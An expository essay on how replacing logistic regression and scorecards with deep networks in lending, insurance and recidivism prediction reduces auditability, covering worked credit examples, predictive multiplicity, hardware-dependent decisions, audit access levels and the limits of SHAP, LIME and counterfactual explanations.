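# What institutions lose in auditability when deep networks replace classical statistical models

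## What makes a statistical model auditable?

Banks, insurers, courts and intelligence agencies use statistical models to estimate what they cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will default, what a driver will cost in claims, or whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, trace the practice in criminal justice back to the 1920s, when researchers predicted success on parole from factors such as age, prior offences and employment. For a long time most of the models were classical, meaning that the modeller chose the form in advance and the parameters were few enough for a person to inspect one by one. Lenders used logistic regression, insurers used the wider family of generalized linear models that includes it, parole boards used point scales, and intelligence analysts used graph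 models such as Bayesian networks and matrix factorization.

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the builder can establish how a model reaches its outputs, test it, and trace and correct an error. A deep network consists of many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and its individual weights have no assigned meaning. When a deep network replaces a classical model, the predictions may improve while outsiders find it harder to check how the model produced them.

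*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability more procedurally, as a system's capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, and says a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. On this account, much of the evidence for an audit comes from logs, data records and documents. This leaves a gap for decisions about individual people, because an auditor could confirm that a lender followed every procedure and still be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant.

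### Four properties and the people who rely on them

Auditability in this fuller sense has four parts. The first is documentation, the written record from which another person could rebuild the model. Internal validators and outside auditors start from it. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) cites requirements from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, for documentation that covers a model from its theory and assumptions to its code, in enough detail to replicate it.

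Validation is an independent check, before and during use, that a model is sound and performs as intended. A bank's own validators do this, and its supervisor relies on their work. Sound practice under the Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

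Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to learn the reasons for it, challenge them and have errors corrected. Courts also rely on it if a dispute reaches them. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and US law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons.

Regulatory acceptance is an authority's willingness to let an institution use a model for a given purpose. It depends on the other properties and on habit. Bücker and colleagues give three reasons why logistic regression remained dominant in credit scoring: auditors already know how to read it, they can monitor it one variable at a time, and a refused customer's score breaks down into a sum. Logistic regression and its relatives still dominate default modelling, according to *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang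 and Fang, 2025).

### One applicant, worked by hand

Suppose a lender looks at three things: credit utilisation (the share of available credit already in use), the number of missed payments, and the years of credit history. Logistic regression turns them into a weighted sum. The sum does not give a probability directly, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and a sum can take any value. It gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. An invented model might read:

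log-odds of default = −1.0 + 2.0 × utilisation + 0.5 × missed payments − 0.10 × years of history

Fitting the model means choosing these four numbers to make the defaults and repayments in past data as probable as possible. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts log-odds z back to a probability.

An applicant who uses 80% of the available credit, has missed one payment and has four years of history gets −1.0 + 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7. That is odds of about two to one, or a default probability of 66.8%. A reference applicant with 30% utilisation, no missed payments and ten years of history gets −1.4, or 19.8%. The two stand 2.1 apart, and the gap splits exactly:

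| Input | Applicant | Reference | Share of the gap in log-odds | In scorecard points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 29 |
| Years of history | 4 | 10 | 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 | 17 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 14 |
| Total | | | 2.1 | 60 |

This breakdown needs no estimation, because the terms add up to the total. But it depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is someone with 70% utilisation and twenty years of history, the short history becomes by far the main reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) includes a similar case, in which the leading factor changes with the credit profiles used for comparison.

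The last column shows the model as a scorecard, which is a logistic regression written as a table of points. Lenders usually choose how many points double the odds of repayment. If the number is 20, one unit of log-odds is worth 20 / ln 2, or about 29 points. In a real scorecard, the modeller also divides each input into bins and gives each bin a "weight of evidence". This is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of all good borrowers who fall into the bin divided by the share of all defaulters who do. The regression then uses these values as its inputs.

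*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) builds two such scorecards from a public set of 150,000 borrower records. In both, a borrower who has never been 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points. A borrower who has been that late once gets −13 or −14, depending on the scorecard, and one who has been that late two or more times gets −28 or −29.

Even with so little, a reviewer can check a good deal, starting with the signs of the coefficients. More utilisation and more missed payments should raise the risk and a longer history should lower it, as they do here. Scorecard builders commonly enforce this by requiring the weight of evidence to move in one direction across the bins. When Bücker and colleagues automatically binned data on home equity credit lines, risk did not move steadily with the months since a borrower's last delinquency. They merged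 two bins by hand to meet a rule of the competition that had supplied the data. Someone who disagrees with the merger can see it in the table and dispute it.

A validator can also check the evidence behind each coefficient. If the coefficient on missed payments is 0.5, one missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.5, or about 1.65, other things equal. With a standard error (the usual measure of how far an estimate might stray by chance) of 0.1, the plausible range for the coefficient is about 0.3 to 0.7. With a standard error of 0.4, the range is about −0.3 to 1.3. That range includes zero, so the data do not show that a missed payment matters, and a validator would ask why it is in the model.

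The reviewer can also recompute the decision and find out what would change it. If the lender refuses everyone above 50%, the applicant's log-odds of default must fall by 0.7. Cutting utilisation from 80% to 45% would be enough, as would seven more years of history. If the missed payment is a clerical error, deleting it lowers the log-odds to 0.2, a default probability of 55%, which is still too high. The applicant has a right to the correction, but both sides can work out with a pocket calculator that it would not change the decision.

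### Boosted trees, deep networks and AUC

The data determined four numbers in this model, and the modeller chose everything else. Poretschkin and Naeven order other methods by how much more the data determine. In logistic regression, the data determine only the parameter values. In decision trees they also determine the rules, and in deep networks they also determine the quantities the rules apply to.

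A decision tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions (is utilisation above 60%? has there been a missed payment?) that ends in a number. A boosted-tree model adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. A person can read any one of the trees, but the sum is harder to read because a single tree may use several inputs, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, a missed payment might add 0.2 to the log-odds for someone with a long history and 0.9 for a newcomer. On tabular data, boosted trees are often the strongest rival to deep networks. Schwartz and colleagues count XGBoost, a popular version of the method, among the best performers in credit scoring.

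A deep network begins with weighted sums of the inputs, as logistic regression does, but it computes many of them and passes each through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the results. The last layer is in effect a logistic regression on the earlier layers' outputs, so a network with no middle layers would be the lender's formula. With two middle layers of 64 units each, a network with the same three inputs has 4,481 parameters, while the formula has four. Two units in a layer could swap places, along with their connections, without changing any prediction, so there is little point in asking what the unit in a given position stands for.

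Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that, for linear models, one can prove that training ends at a unique solution, a guarantee that deep networks lack. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) lists sensitivity to the starting point among the features that make deep networks' learning hard to understand.

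The usual measure for comparing such models is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a defaulter) above a random negative one. For example, if the applicant above defaults and the reference applicant repays, the model has ranked that pair correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Poretschkin and Naeven let an algorithm choose the bins and variables for one of their scorecards and chose them by hand for the other. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.8517 and 0.8502. The gap was wider on average precision, a measure better suited to rare outcomes such as default, at 0.3737 against 0.3602. The AUC also does not reflect the level of the probabilities. Doubling every log-odds in the lender's model would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but it would raise the applicant's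 stated risk from 66.8% to 80.2%.

How a model is built may also matter in law. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but it remains unclear whether a plain logistic regression counts as "AI" under the Act. Poretschkin and Naeven see a much stronger case for classifying the scorecard with algorithmic bins as AI than the handmade one, although the two finished tables look alike.

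### Where the classical ideal fails

Reading the sign of a coefficient is less safe than the worked example suggests. Lipton gives the case of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and the vaccine halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 2% to 1% among the young. Then 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people fall ill, compared with 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model without age would give vaccination a positive coefficient, and a model with age would give it a negative one. Both would correctly summarize their inputs, but a reviewer who read the first coefficient as the vaccine's effect would wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

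Many inputs in credit data move together in this way. Modellers check for this with the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other inputs predict the one in question. Poretschkin and Naeven dropped any variable with a factor above 10. At that level, the other inputs account for 90% of the variable's variation, and the standard error of its coefficient is about three times what it would be if the variable were uncorrelated with them. This check can find unstable coefficients, but it can't detect that a variable was never collected.

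A large model is also harder to audit. Researchers call a model *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole of it and run it by hand, and *decomposable* if each of its parts makes sense separately. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps to this distinction. The three-input model is both. A credit data set often starts with hundreds of candidate variables. A logistic regression that kept 300 of them would still be a sum, but no one could hold it in mind or notice that items 41 and 212 nearly cancel out. Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a linear model of very high dimension. That seems right in principle, and it also supports using short scorecards, which shortlisting variables normally produces.

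### Form, secrecy and data

A lender could also keep the four-number formula secret. The applicant would then be as unable to inspect it as any deep network, even though its mathematics had not changed. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes deliberate corporate or state secrecy from the opacity that comes with machine learning algorithms and their scale. It also lists technical illiteracy, which depends on the reader. A scorecard is opaque to someone who has never learned about log-odds, and teaching can remove that opacity.

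If a model is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure can fix that. Critics long called the score of the German credit bureau SCHUFA a black box. In March 2026, SCHUFA announced a new score that uses twelve criteria instead of about 100, and it calls this "the world's first completely transparent score". In September, however, reporters found that other SCHUFA models were still in use alongside it, including a separate score for mortgages (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). In October, Germany's highest civil court was considering how much SCHUFA had to tell people about its method (ntv, 2026, *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*).

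Institutions usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets and the fear that people will game the system. The fear of gaming has some basis. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their ratings by asking for higher credit limits. If the applicant above doubled their limit, utilisation would fall to 40% and the default probability to 47.5%, below the lender's cut-off, without any debt being repaid. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, answer that such claims can also shield an institution's own bad choices, so they shouldn't be accepted without scrutiny. They propose partial disclosure, or disclosure only to certain audiences, and point out that institutions can publish error rates without revealing anything useful to competitors or people trying to game the system.

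Opacity of form remains even when everything about a model is public. The lender could post all 4,481 weights of the small network online, and a reader could recompute any score from them without learning what role the missed payment played. The remedies are technical, either a simpler model or a second method that explains the first.

Even the simplest formula can be hard to audit when its data are opaque. Suppose the lender keeps the equation but replaces utilisation with a "stability index" that another firm derived from phone records. The coefficient of 2.0 is still legible, but the reviewer cannot say what a value of 0.8 means, and the applicant cannot tell whether it is wrong. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) likewise treats the informational content of data as a source of opacity separate from the processing method and the power to withhold information. Institutions can make the data less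 opaque by recording where each input came from, or by using fewer and plainer inputs.

In practice the causes often occur together. A bank that buys a deep network from a vendor and feeds it raw transaction histories faces all three, and the vendor may not hand over the code, the data or the method, as the Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges. If the bank then cannot explain a refusal, the type of model is only one possible cause.

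## What can a reviewer no longer check when a deep network takes over?

Suppose the lender replaces the four-number formula with a network that uses the same three inputs. The smallest useful network has a hidden layer of two units and an output layer. With u for utilisation, m for missed payments and y for years of history, an invented one might read:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.2 + 2.0u + 1.0m − 0.1y)

unit 2 = max(0, −1.0 + 1.0u + 1.0m − 0.2y)

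log-odds of default = −0.5 + 0.5 × unit 1 − 0.8 × unit 2

Each of the two middle units has three weights and a constant, and the output layer has two weights and a constant, so the network has 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 parameters. In general, a layer with p inputs and q units has q × (p + 1) parameters. With two middle layers of 64 units each, the network would have 256 + 4,160 + 65 = 4,481 parameters.

The applicant in the worked example has 80% utilisation, one missed payment and four years of history, so unit 1 equals 2.4 and unit 2 equals zero. The log-odds are 0.7, the same as under the old formula. Without the missed payment they are 0.2, which also matches the old formula. A reviewer who tried only these two cases would see no difference between the models.

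### Why a single weight means nothing

As in any layer, the two units could swap places without changing a prediction, and a layer of 64 units allows about 10^89 orderings. Multiplying all four numbers in unit 1 by ten and dividing its output weight by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged, because max(0, 10a) equals 10 × max(0, a). But the unit's weight on missed payments changes from 1 to 10. Any positive factor would work, so a reviewer can't tell from the size of that weight alone how much a missed payment matters. The sign alone isn't enough either, because unit 2 has a positive weight on missed payments but lowers the risk through its negative output weight.

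A reviewer could remove this ambiguity by sorting the units and fixing their scale, but the individual parameters would still have no meaning. The effect of a weight would depend on the other weights and on whether its unit is above zero for a given applicant.

The reviewer also loses the standard errors. In logistic regression, a coefficient's standard error depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the coefficients move away from their best values. Software collects these curvatures in a matrix and inverts it. In the network, rescaling a unit changes the parameters without changing the fit, so the curvature in that direction is zero, the matrix has no inverse, and the formula yields no standard errors. The small network has two such flat directions, and the network with 4,481 parameters has 128. Modellers often add a penalty on large weights, which fixes the scale, but the usual formula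 assumes an unpenalised fit with a single best solution.

A reviewer of a network also has no single number to test to see whether an input matters. In the lender's formula, "missed payments do not matter" means that one coefficient is zero. In the small network, two first-layer weights would have to be zero, and in the larger network, 64 would.

Validators can test predictions instead. They can retrain the network without the missed-payments variable and see whether it does worse on new data. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) applies a strict standard to such comparisons, accepting a difference between two models only if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero for every random seed in a list fixed beforehand. (The seed determines the starting weights and the other random choices in training.) The paper acknowledges that this does not control the error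 rate across many comparisons taken together. Such a test can show that a variable helps prediction, but not how much one more missed payment adds to an applicant's risk.

Checking several random seeds is worthwhile. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) uses neural networks to find which variables in data on democratization are needed to forecast which others. The main text reports 84 links, all from one seed. With four other seeds, the count fell as low as 59, and only 49 of the 84 links appeared in all five runs. The finding that most links are nonlinear held across seeds.

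### Which way does a missed payment push?

If the applicant has a second missed payment, the default probability rises from 66.8% to 76.9% under the lender's formula but falls to 59.9% under the network, because unit 2 is now above zero and subtracts 0.8.

The network in effect applies a different logistic regression in each region of the input space. Where only unit 1 is above zero, the formula is −0.4 + 1.0u + 0.5m − 0.05y, which looks sensible. Where both units are above zero, it is 0.4 + 0.2u − 0.3m + 0.11y, so missed payments (m) lower the predicted risk and a longer history (y) raises it. A reviewer can easily read either formula. But a single layer of 64 units can divide the space of three inputs into as many as 43,745 regions, and a second layer divides them further.

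Ordinary training does not prevent such reversals. It minimises error on past records, which may include few people with short histories and several missed payments. A lender that wants a guarantee has to build it into the network. The simplest way is to code every input so that larger values mean more risk, and forbid negative weights everywhere except in the constants. No increase in an input can then lower the score. With units of this type, however, non-negative weights allow an effect to stay level or grow steeper but never to taper off, so modellers who need tapering use more elaborate designs.

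The same constraint works for other models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built replacement point scores with no negative coefficients, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score, and imposed the same rule on a boosted-tree model. Anyone can confirm the rule by reading a point score, but a reviewer needs the weights or the training code to confirm it in a network.

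### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Many models often fit the same data and meet the same training objective about equally well. Researchers call such a training process underspecified. As a result, models of nearly equal accuracy can give different answers for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, construct an extreme case with 100 people and two yes-or-no inputs. Four linear classifiers each get 75 people right, but any two of them disagree about 50 people, and no person gets the same prediction from all four. Accuracy limits this disagreement because two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

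Changing a network's random seed is enough to produce a competing model. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times on the same simulated data, changing only the seed, and compared the predictions for 10,000 test cases. The results below come from models trained on 5,000 records and cover people whose true risk was 50% to 60%, close to the decision threshold of about 53%. The spread is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of a person's predicted risks.

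| Model | Parameters | Overall accuracy | Spread of predicted risk | Pairs of runs that disagree on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fit | 6 | 74.0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Logistic regression, stochastic fit | 6 | 74.0% | 10.7 points | 13.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer | 281 | 74.3% | 6.9 points | 7.9% |
| Network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 74.0% | 9.5 points | 11.1% |

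Someone who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer any of these models. Far from the threshold, decisions hardly ever changed.

The second row complicates the case against networks, because logistic regression was less stable than either network when Miller and Blume fitted it by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method they also used for the networks. But this is easy to correct for logistic regression, because a deterministic solver finds its unique solution every time. For a network, fixing the seed would make the result repeatable, but the choice of seed would still be arbitrary.

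Logistic regression also depends on which people are in the training data. When Miller and Blume drew new data for every run, pairs of deterministic logistic regressions disagreed 11.6% of the time in this group, compared with 14.9% and 17.3% for the networks. Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect on networks as comparable to that of new training data, but in their tables the spread from the seed is somewhat more than half the spread from new data with 5,000 training records, and a little over a quarter of it with 500. In data from a trial of heart attack patients, the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but mostly among patients far above the 7% risk threshold, whose classification did not change.

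Multiplicity is common among simple models too. Marx and colleagues used linear classifiers on records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial recidivism tool. A classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed the prediction for over 17% of people, and for 44% the prediction depended on which such classifier was used. In a similar experiment in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), 100 random forests, each an average of many decision trees, agreed almost completely about some people in the COMPAS data and split over others. For RisCanvi, Singh and Castillo found 78 point scores of similar accuracy and fairness. Pairs of these scores agreed on 91% of prisoners on average, although their coefficients varied widely. For about 30% of prisoners, at least one score disagreed with the rest.

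Scorecards have this problem too, but their builders can measure it better. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues can compute exactly how many people at least one competing model would treat differently. A network's builder can only retrain many times and count those people, which gives a lower bound.

Two networks can also make the same decision while relying on different features. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks in each of several settings, varying the starting weights, the order of the data or the units randomly switched off during training. Varying the starting weights often caused the most disagreement in predictions. On tabular data, it generally also caused the most disagreement about which features mattered, even where the predictions matched. If that happens in lending,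 a refused applicant might get a different reason each time the lender retrains its network.

One remedy is to average many models. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging, which averages models trained on random subsets of the data, can make any algorithm with bounded predictions stable across seeds. But an average of 100 networks is even harder to interpret than one network. Singh and Castillo instead give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the competing scores assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A third remedy is to treat disagreement between models as a warning. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that disagreement can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and a lender could send the cases on which models disagree to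 a human underwriter.

### Same weights, different computer

Even a finished model can give different decisions on different machines, because rounding depends on the processor and the software settings. A decision changes when the rounding error is larger than the distance between a person's score and the threshold.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how often this happens. They took 204,204 test records from four public data sets, on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmission. They ran the same trained models on each under different computing conditions: logistic regression, a network with two hidden layers, boosted trees and a language model with 4 billion parameters. The reference was 64-bit arithmetic. Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed no decision for any model. Boosted trees, which compare and add numbers instead of multiplying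 matrices, changed none on any processor tested. The other results were:

| Model | Decisions changed by coarser multiplication, same weights | Decisions changed by reduced-precision deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 206 to 2,597 |
| Neural network | 0 to 44 | 134 to 1,812 |
| Language model | 4 to 41 | 448 to 3,654 |

The ranges cover different processors and settings. Some widely used software uses coarser multiplication by default. Reduced precision stores or processes numbers in 16 or 8 bits to save time and memory, and for the first two models it also rounds the weights. Under reduced precision, logistic regression lost its advantage, and in the harshest condition more of its decisions changed than the network's. An ordinary point score would not change even in 16 bits, because small whole numbers add exactly.

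The changes in the middle column affected at most 0.02% of decisions, but which people were affected depended on the hardware. Coarser multiplication changed 41 of the language model's decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another. Of the people affected on at least one processor, only 38% were affected on both.

The results are more reassuring for audits of whole groups. Coarser multiplication changed no fairness verdict under the tests that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance. No condition changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a hiring procedure if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The most striking reversal was in a larger language model that classified people as employed or not. In 8-bit form it selected 54% of them instead of 45%, and it passed a test for gaps between men and women that it had failed in 32-bit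 form. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer, because the gap in selection rates was again over the limit when they made both versions select the same number of people. Retraining caused more instability than arithmetic did, since a new seed changed 6 of the ordinary network's 60 verdicts.

### What a reviewer can still test

A reviewer can still do much of validation without reading the model. A bank can measure a network's accuracy on borrowers held out of training. It can check calibration, for example whether about 200 of every 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% default. It can compare error rates between men and women or between regions, and it can run stress tests, for example on the files of borrowers from a recession. It can also log the inputs, output and model version for each decision so that someone can rerun the case later. Given Zhang and Chu's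 results, the logs should also record the processor and the numerical precision. New York City's rules for bias audits and US guidance on banks' models do not cover numerical precision.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a good case for this kind of testing. It treats black-box access, in which the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. This access works for any type of model and shows how the actual system behaves. However, testing can miss a reversal like the one in the small network, because held-out accuracy and calibration are averages and the reversal could occur where the data include too few borrowers to affect them.

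### Decisions, scores or internals

How much an outsider can establish depends on what the institution reveals. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) estimates how many queries a fairness audit needs. The auditor tests whether a network's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. After examining each record, the auditor uses a statistic to compare how well the evidence fits a gap above that limit and a gap below it. The audit stops when the evidence is strong enough either way, or after 4,000 records.

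On Californian census data, where one network had a true gap of 9.2 points, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries with decisions only, 2,157 with probability scores and 708 with log-odds. On another data set, where the gap was 17.2 points, the averages were 191, 94 and 77. Scores and log-odds brought no consistent improvement when the audit covered only people who actually had high incomes, where the gaps were about 8 points and most audits that used decisions alone ended without a verdict. Audits with the more detailed output also test something slightly different, the gap in average scores, and a model can have equal average scores but make unequal decisions.

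The decision-only audit would take just as many queries if the model were a secret scorecard that made the same decisions. The type of model matters when the auditor wants to know how the scores arise. Suppose an auditor knows that the lender uses a logistic regression with three inputs and can see the log-odds it produces. Four queries are enough to recover the whole model, one with every input at zero and one with each input in turn raised to 1. The same four queries to the small network return −0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.45. These values fit the sensible formula of the first patch exactly, but they don't reveal the patch where missed payments lower the risk.

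Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. A classical model's known form supplies such an assumption. They add that black-box results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers without fixing the flaw.

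With white-box access, the auditor also sees the weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input. For a credit network, the gradient at an applicant's file gives the coefficients of that applicant's patch. The auditor can use gradients to search for reversals rather than finding them by chance. This advantage should grow with the number of inputs, since with only three an auditor could try a fine grid of values instead. Most of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite for white-box access comes from language and image models, and they concede that thorough analysis of large networks remains an open problem.

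One proposal for protecting trade secrets is to have auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's premises, or through remote access that does not let them copy the weights. Auditors could then examine a model that is kept secret from the public, but its form would still make it hard to understand.

Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data and the results of internal tests. For predictive multiplicity, this access matters more than the weights. An auditor with only the weights can recompute every refusal, but needs the training data and code to find out how many refused applicants a model trained with another random seed would have accepted.

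## Do explanation methods restore what was lost?

A lender that replaces its formula with a network still has to give refused applicants a reason. It can no longer read the reason off the coefficients, so it runs a second method on the finished model to produce what researchers call a post-hoc explanation of each output. Shapley values divide the score among the inputs. LIME approximates the model near one applicant with a simple formula. Counterfactual explanations identify a change to the applicant's file that would have reversed the decision. LIME and SHAP, the standard implementation of Shapley values, are widely used in finance, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk.

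### Dividing the score with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the revenue of a joint venture among its members. For a credit model, the method starts from a reference applicant's file and switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, recording how far the log-odds move at each switch. The movement can depend on the order, so the method goes through every order and takes the average. For input j out of n inputs, the result is

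φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out j, and v(S) is the log-odds of a file with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

In the lender's original formula, each switch has the same effect whatever order the switches are made in, so the Shapley values match the exact split found earlier: 1.0 for utilisation, 0.6 for the short history and 0.5 for the missed payment.

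Now suppose the lender adds an interaction term, 1.0 × (utilisation − 0.3) × missed payments, so that a missed payment counts for more when someone already uses much of their credit. The term adds 0.5 to the applicant's log-odds and nothing to the reference applicant's. This raises the applicant's default probability to 76.9% and widens the log-odds gap between the two from 2.1 to 2.6. Utilisation now moves the log-odds by 1.0 if it switches before the missed payment and by 1.5 if it switches after. Each happens in half of the orders, so utilisation's Shapley value is the average, 1.25. The same calculation gives 0.75 for the missed payment.

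| Input | Shapley value | Changed alone in the reference file | Changed back alone in the applicant's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Missed payment | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Short history | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total (true gap 2.6) | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Changing one input at a time either leaves out the joint effect or counts it twice, while Shapley values add up to the total change in the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that only one explanation in a broad additive class has a certain set of desirable properties. But the choice of method still affects which reasons the applicant is given. The second reason for refusal is the missed payment under Shapley values, but the short history if the lender changes one input at a time from the reference file.

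Splitting joint effects can hide the most useful reason. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example in which a short history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

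Explanation methods that change one input at a time can miss factors that affect the result. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor.

The formula needs 2^n versions of each file for n inputs, which is eight for three inputs but over a million for twenty. SHAP software usually works from a sample of these versions and averages over many reference records instead of one. Many of the versions combine values that no real person could have, such as an age of 22 and thirty years of credit history, so the explanation partly depends on how the model behaves where it had no training data.

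### Fitting a line nearby with LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a decision without a reference applicant. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and a penalty keeps the formula short.

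For the lender's original formula, with no penalty, LIME would return the true coefficients, which are 2.0 for utilisation, 0.5 for missed payments and −0.10 for years of history. By size, missed payments rank second and history last, whereas the Shapley values put history second. Both methods describe the formula correctly, but LIME gives the effect of one more unit, while Shapley values give the applicant's distance from the reference in log-odds. The LIME ranking also depends on the units, because measuring history in decades would change its coefficient to −1.0 and move it into second place.

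For a network, the answer can also depend on how much the altered copies differ from the original. In the small network of the previous section, the applicant's log-odds with zero, one, two and three missed payments are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. A line fitted to the first three points has a slope of 0.10 per missed payment, but adding the fourth point changes the slope to −0.06. The lender's choice of range therefore determines whether the applicant's one missed payment appears as a reason for refusal or a point in the applicant's favour.

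### Searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby file that would have led to the other decision. In the model with the interaction term and a cut-off of 50%, the applicant's log-odds of 1.2 must fall to zero. Cutting utilisation from 80% to 40% would achieve this, as would twelve more years of history. Correcting the missed payment would be enough only if utilisation also fell to 70%. Which of these files is nearest depends on how the lender weighs a year of history against ten points of utilisation.

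With more inputs, there are many more counterfactual explanations to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants described by 20 features. With a common black-box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They also tested whether counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees worked for logistic regression. For a typical applicant on whom the two models agreed, fewer than half did. An applicant who follows a lender's advice may therefore still be rejected if the lender has since changed its model.

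### How much the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) includes interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

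The paper then compares six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on several types of model. For a network trained on records of defendants scored by COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which have more features. They disagreed at least as much on networks as on logistic regression.

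Explanation methods disagree even about logistic regression, a model anyone can read directly. As the LIME example shows, methods can differ because they measure different things, and a lender can remove this part of the problem by specifying what it wants measured. But with a network, a reviewer has no readable formula against which to check the explanations.

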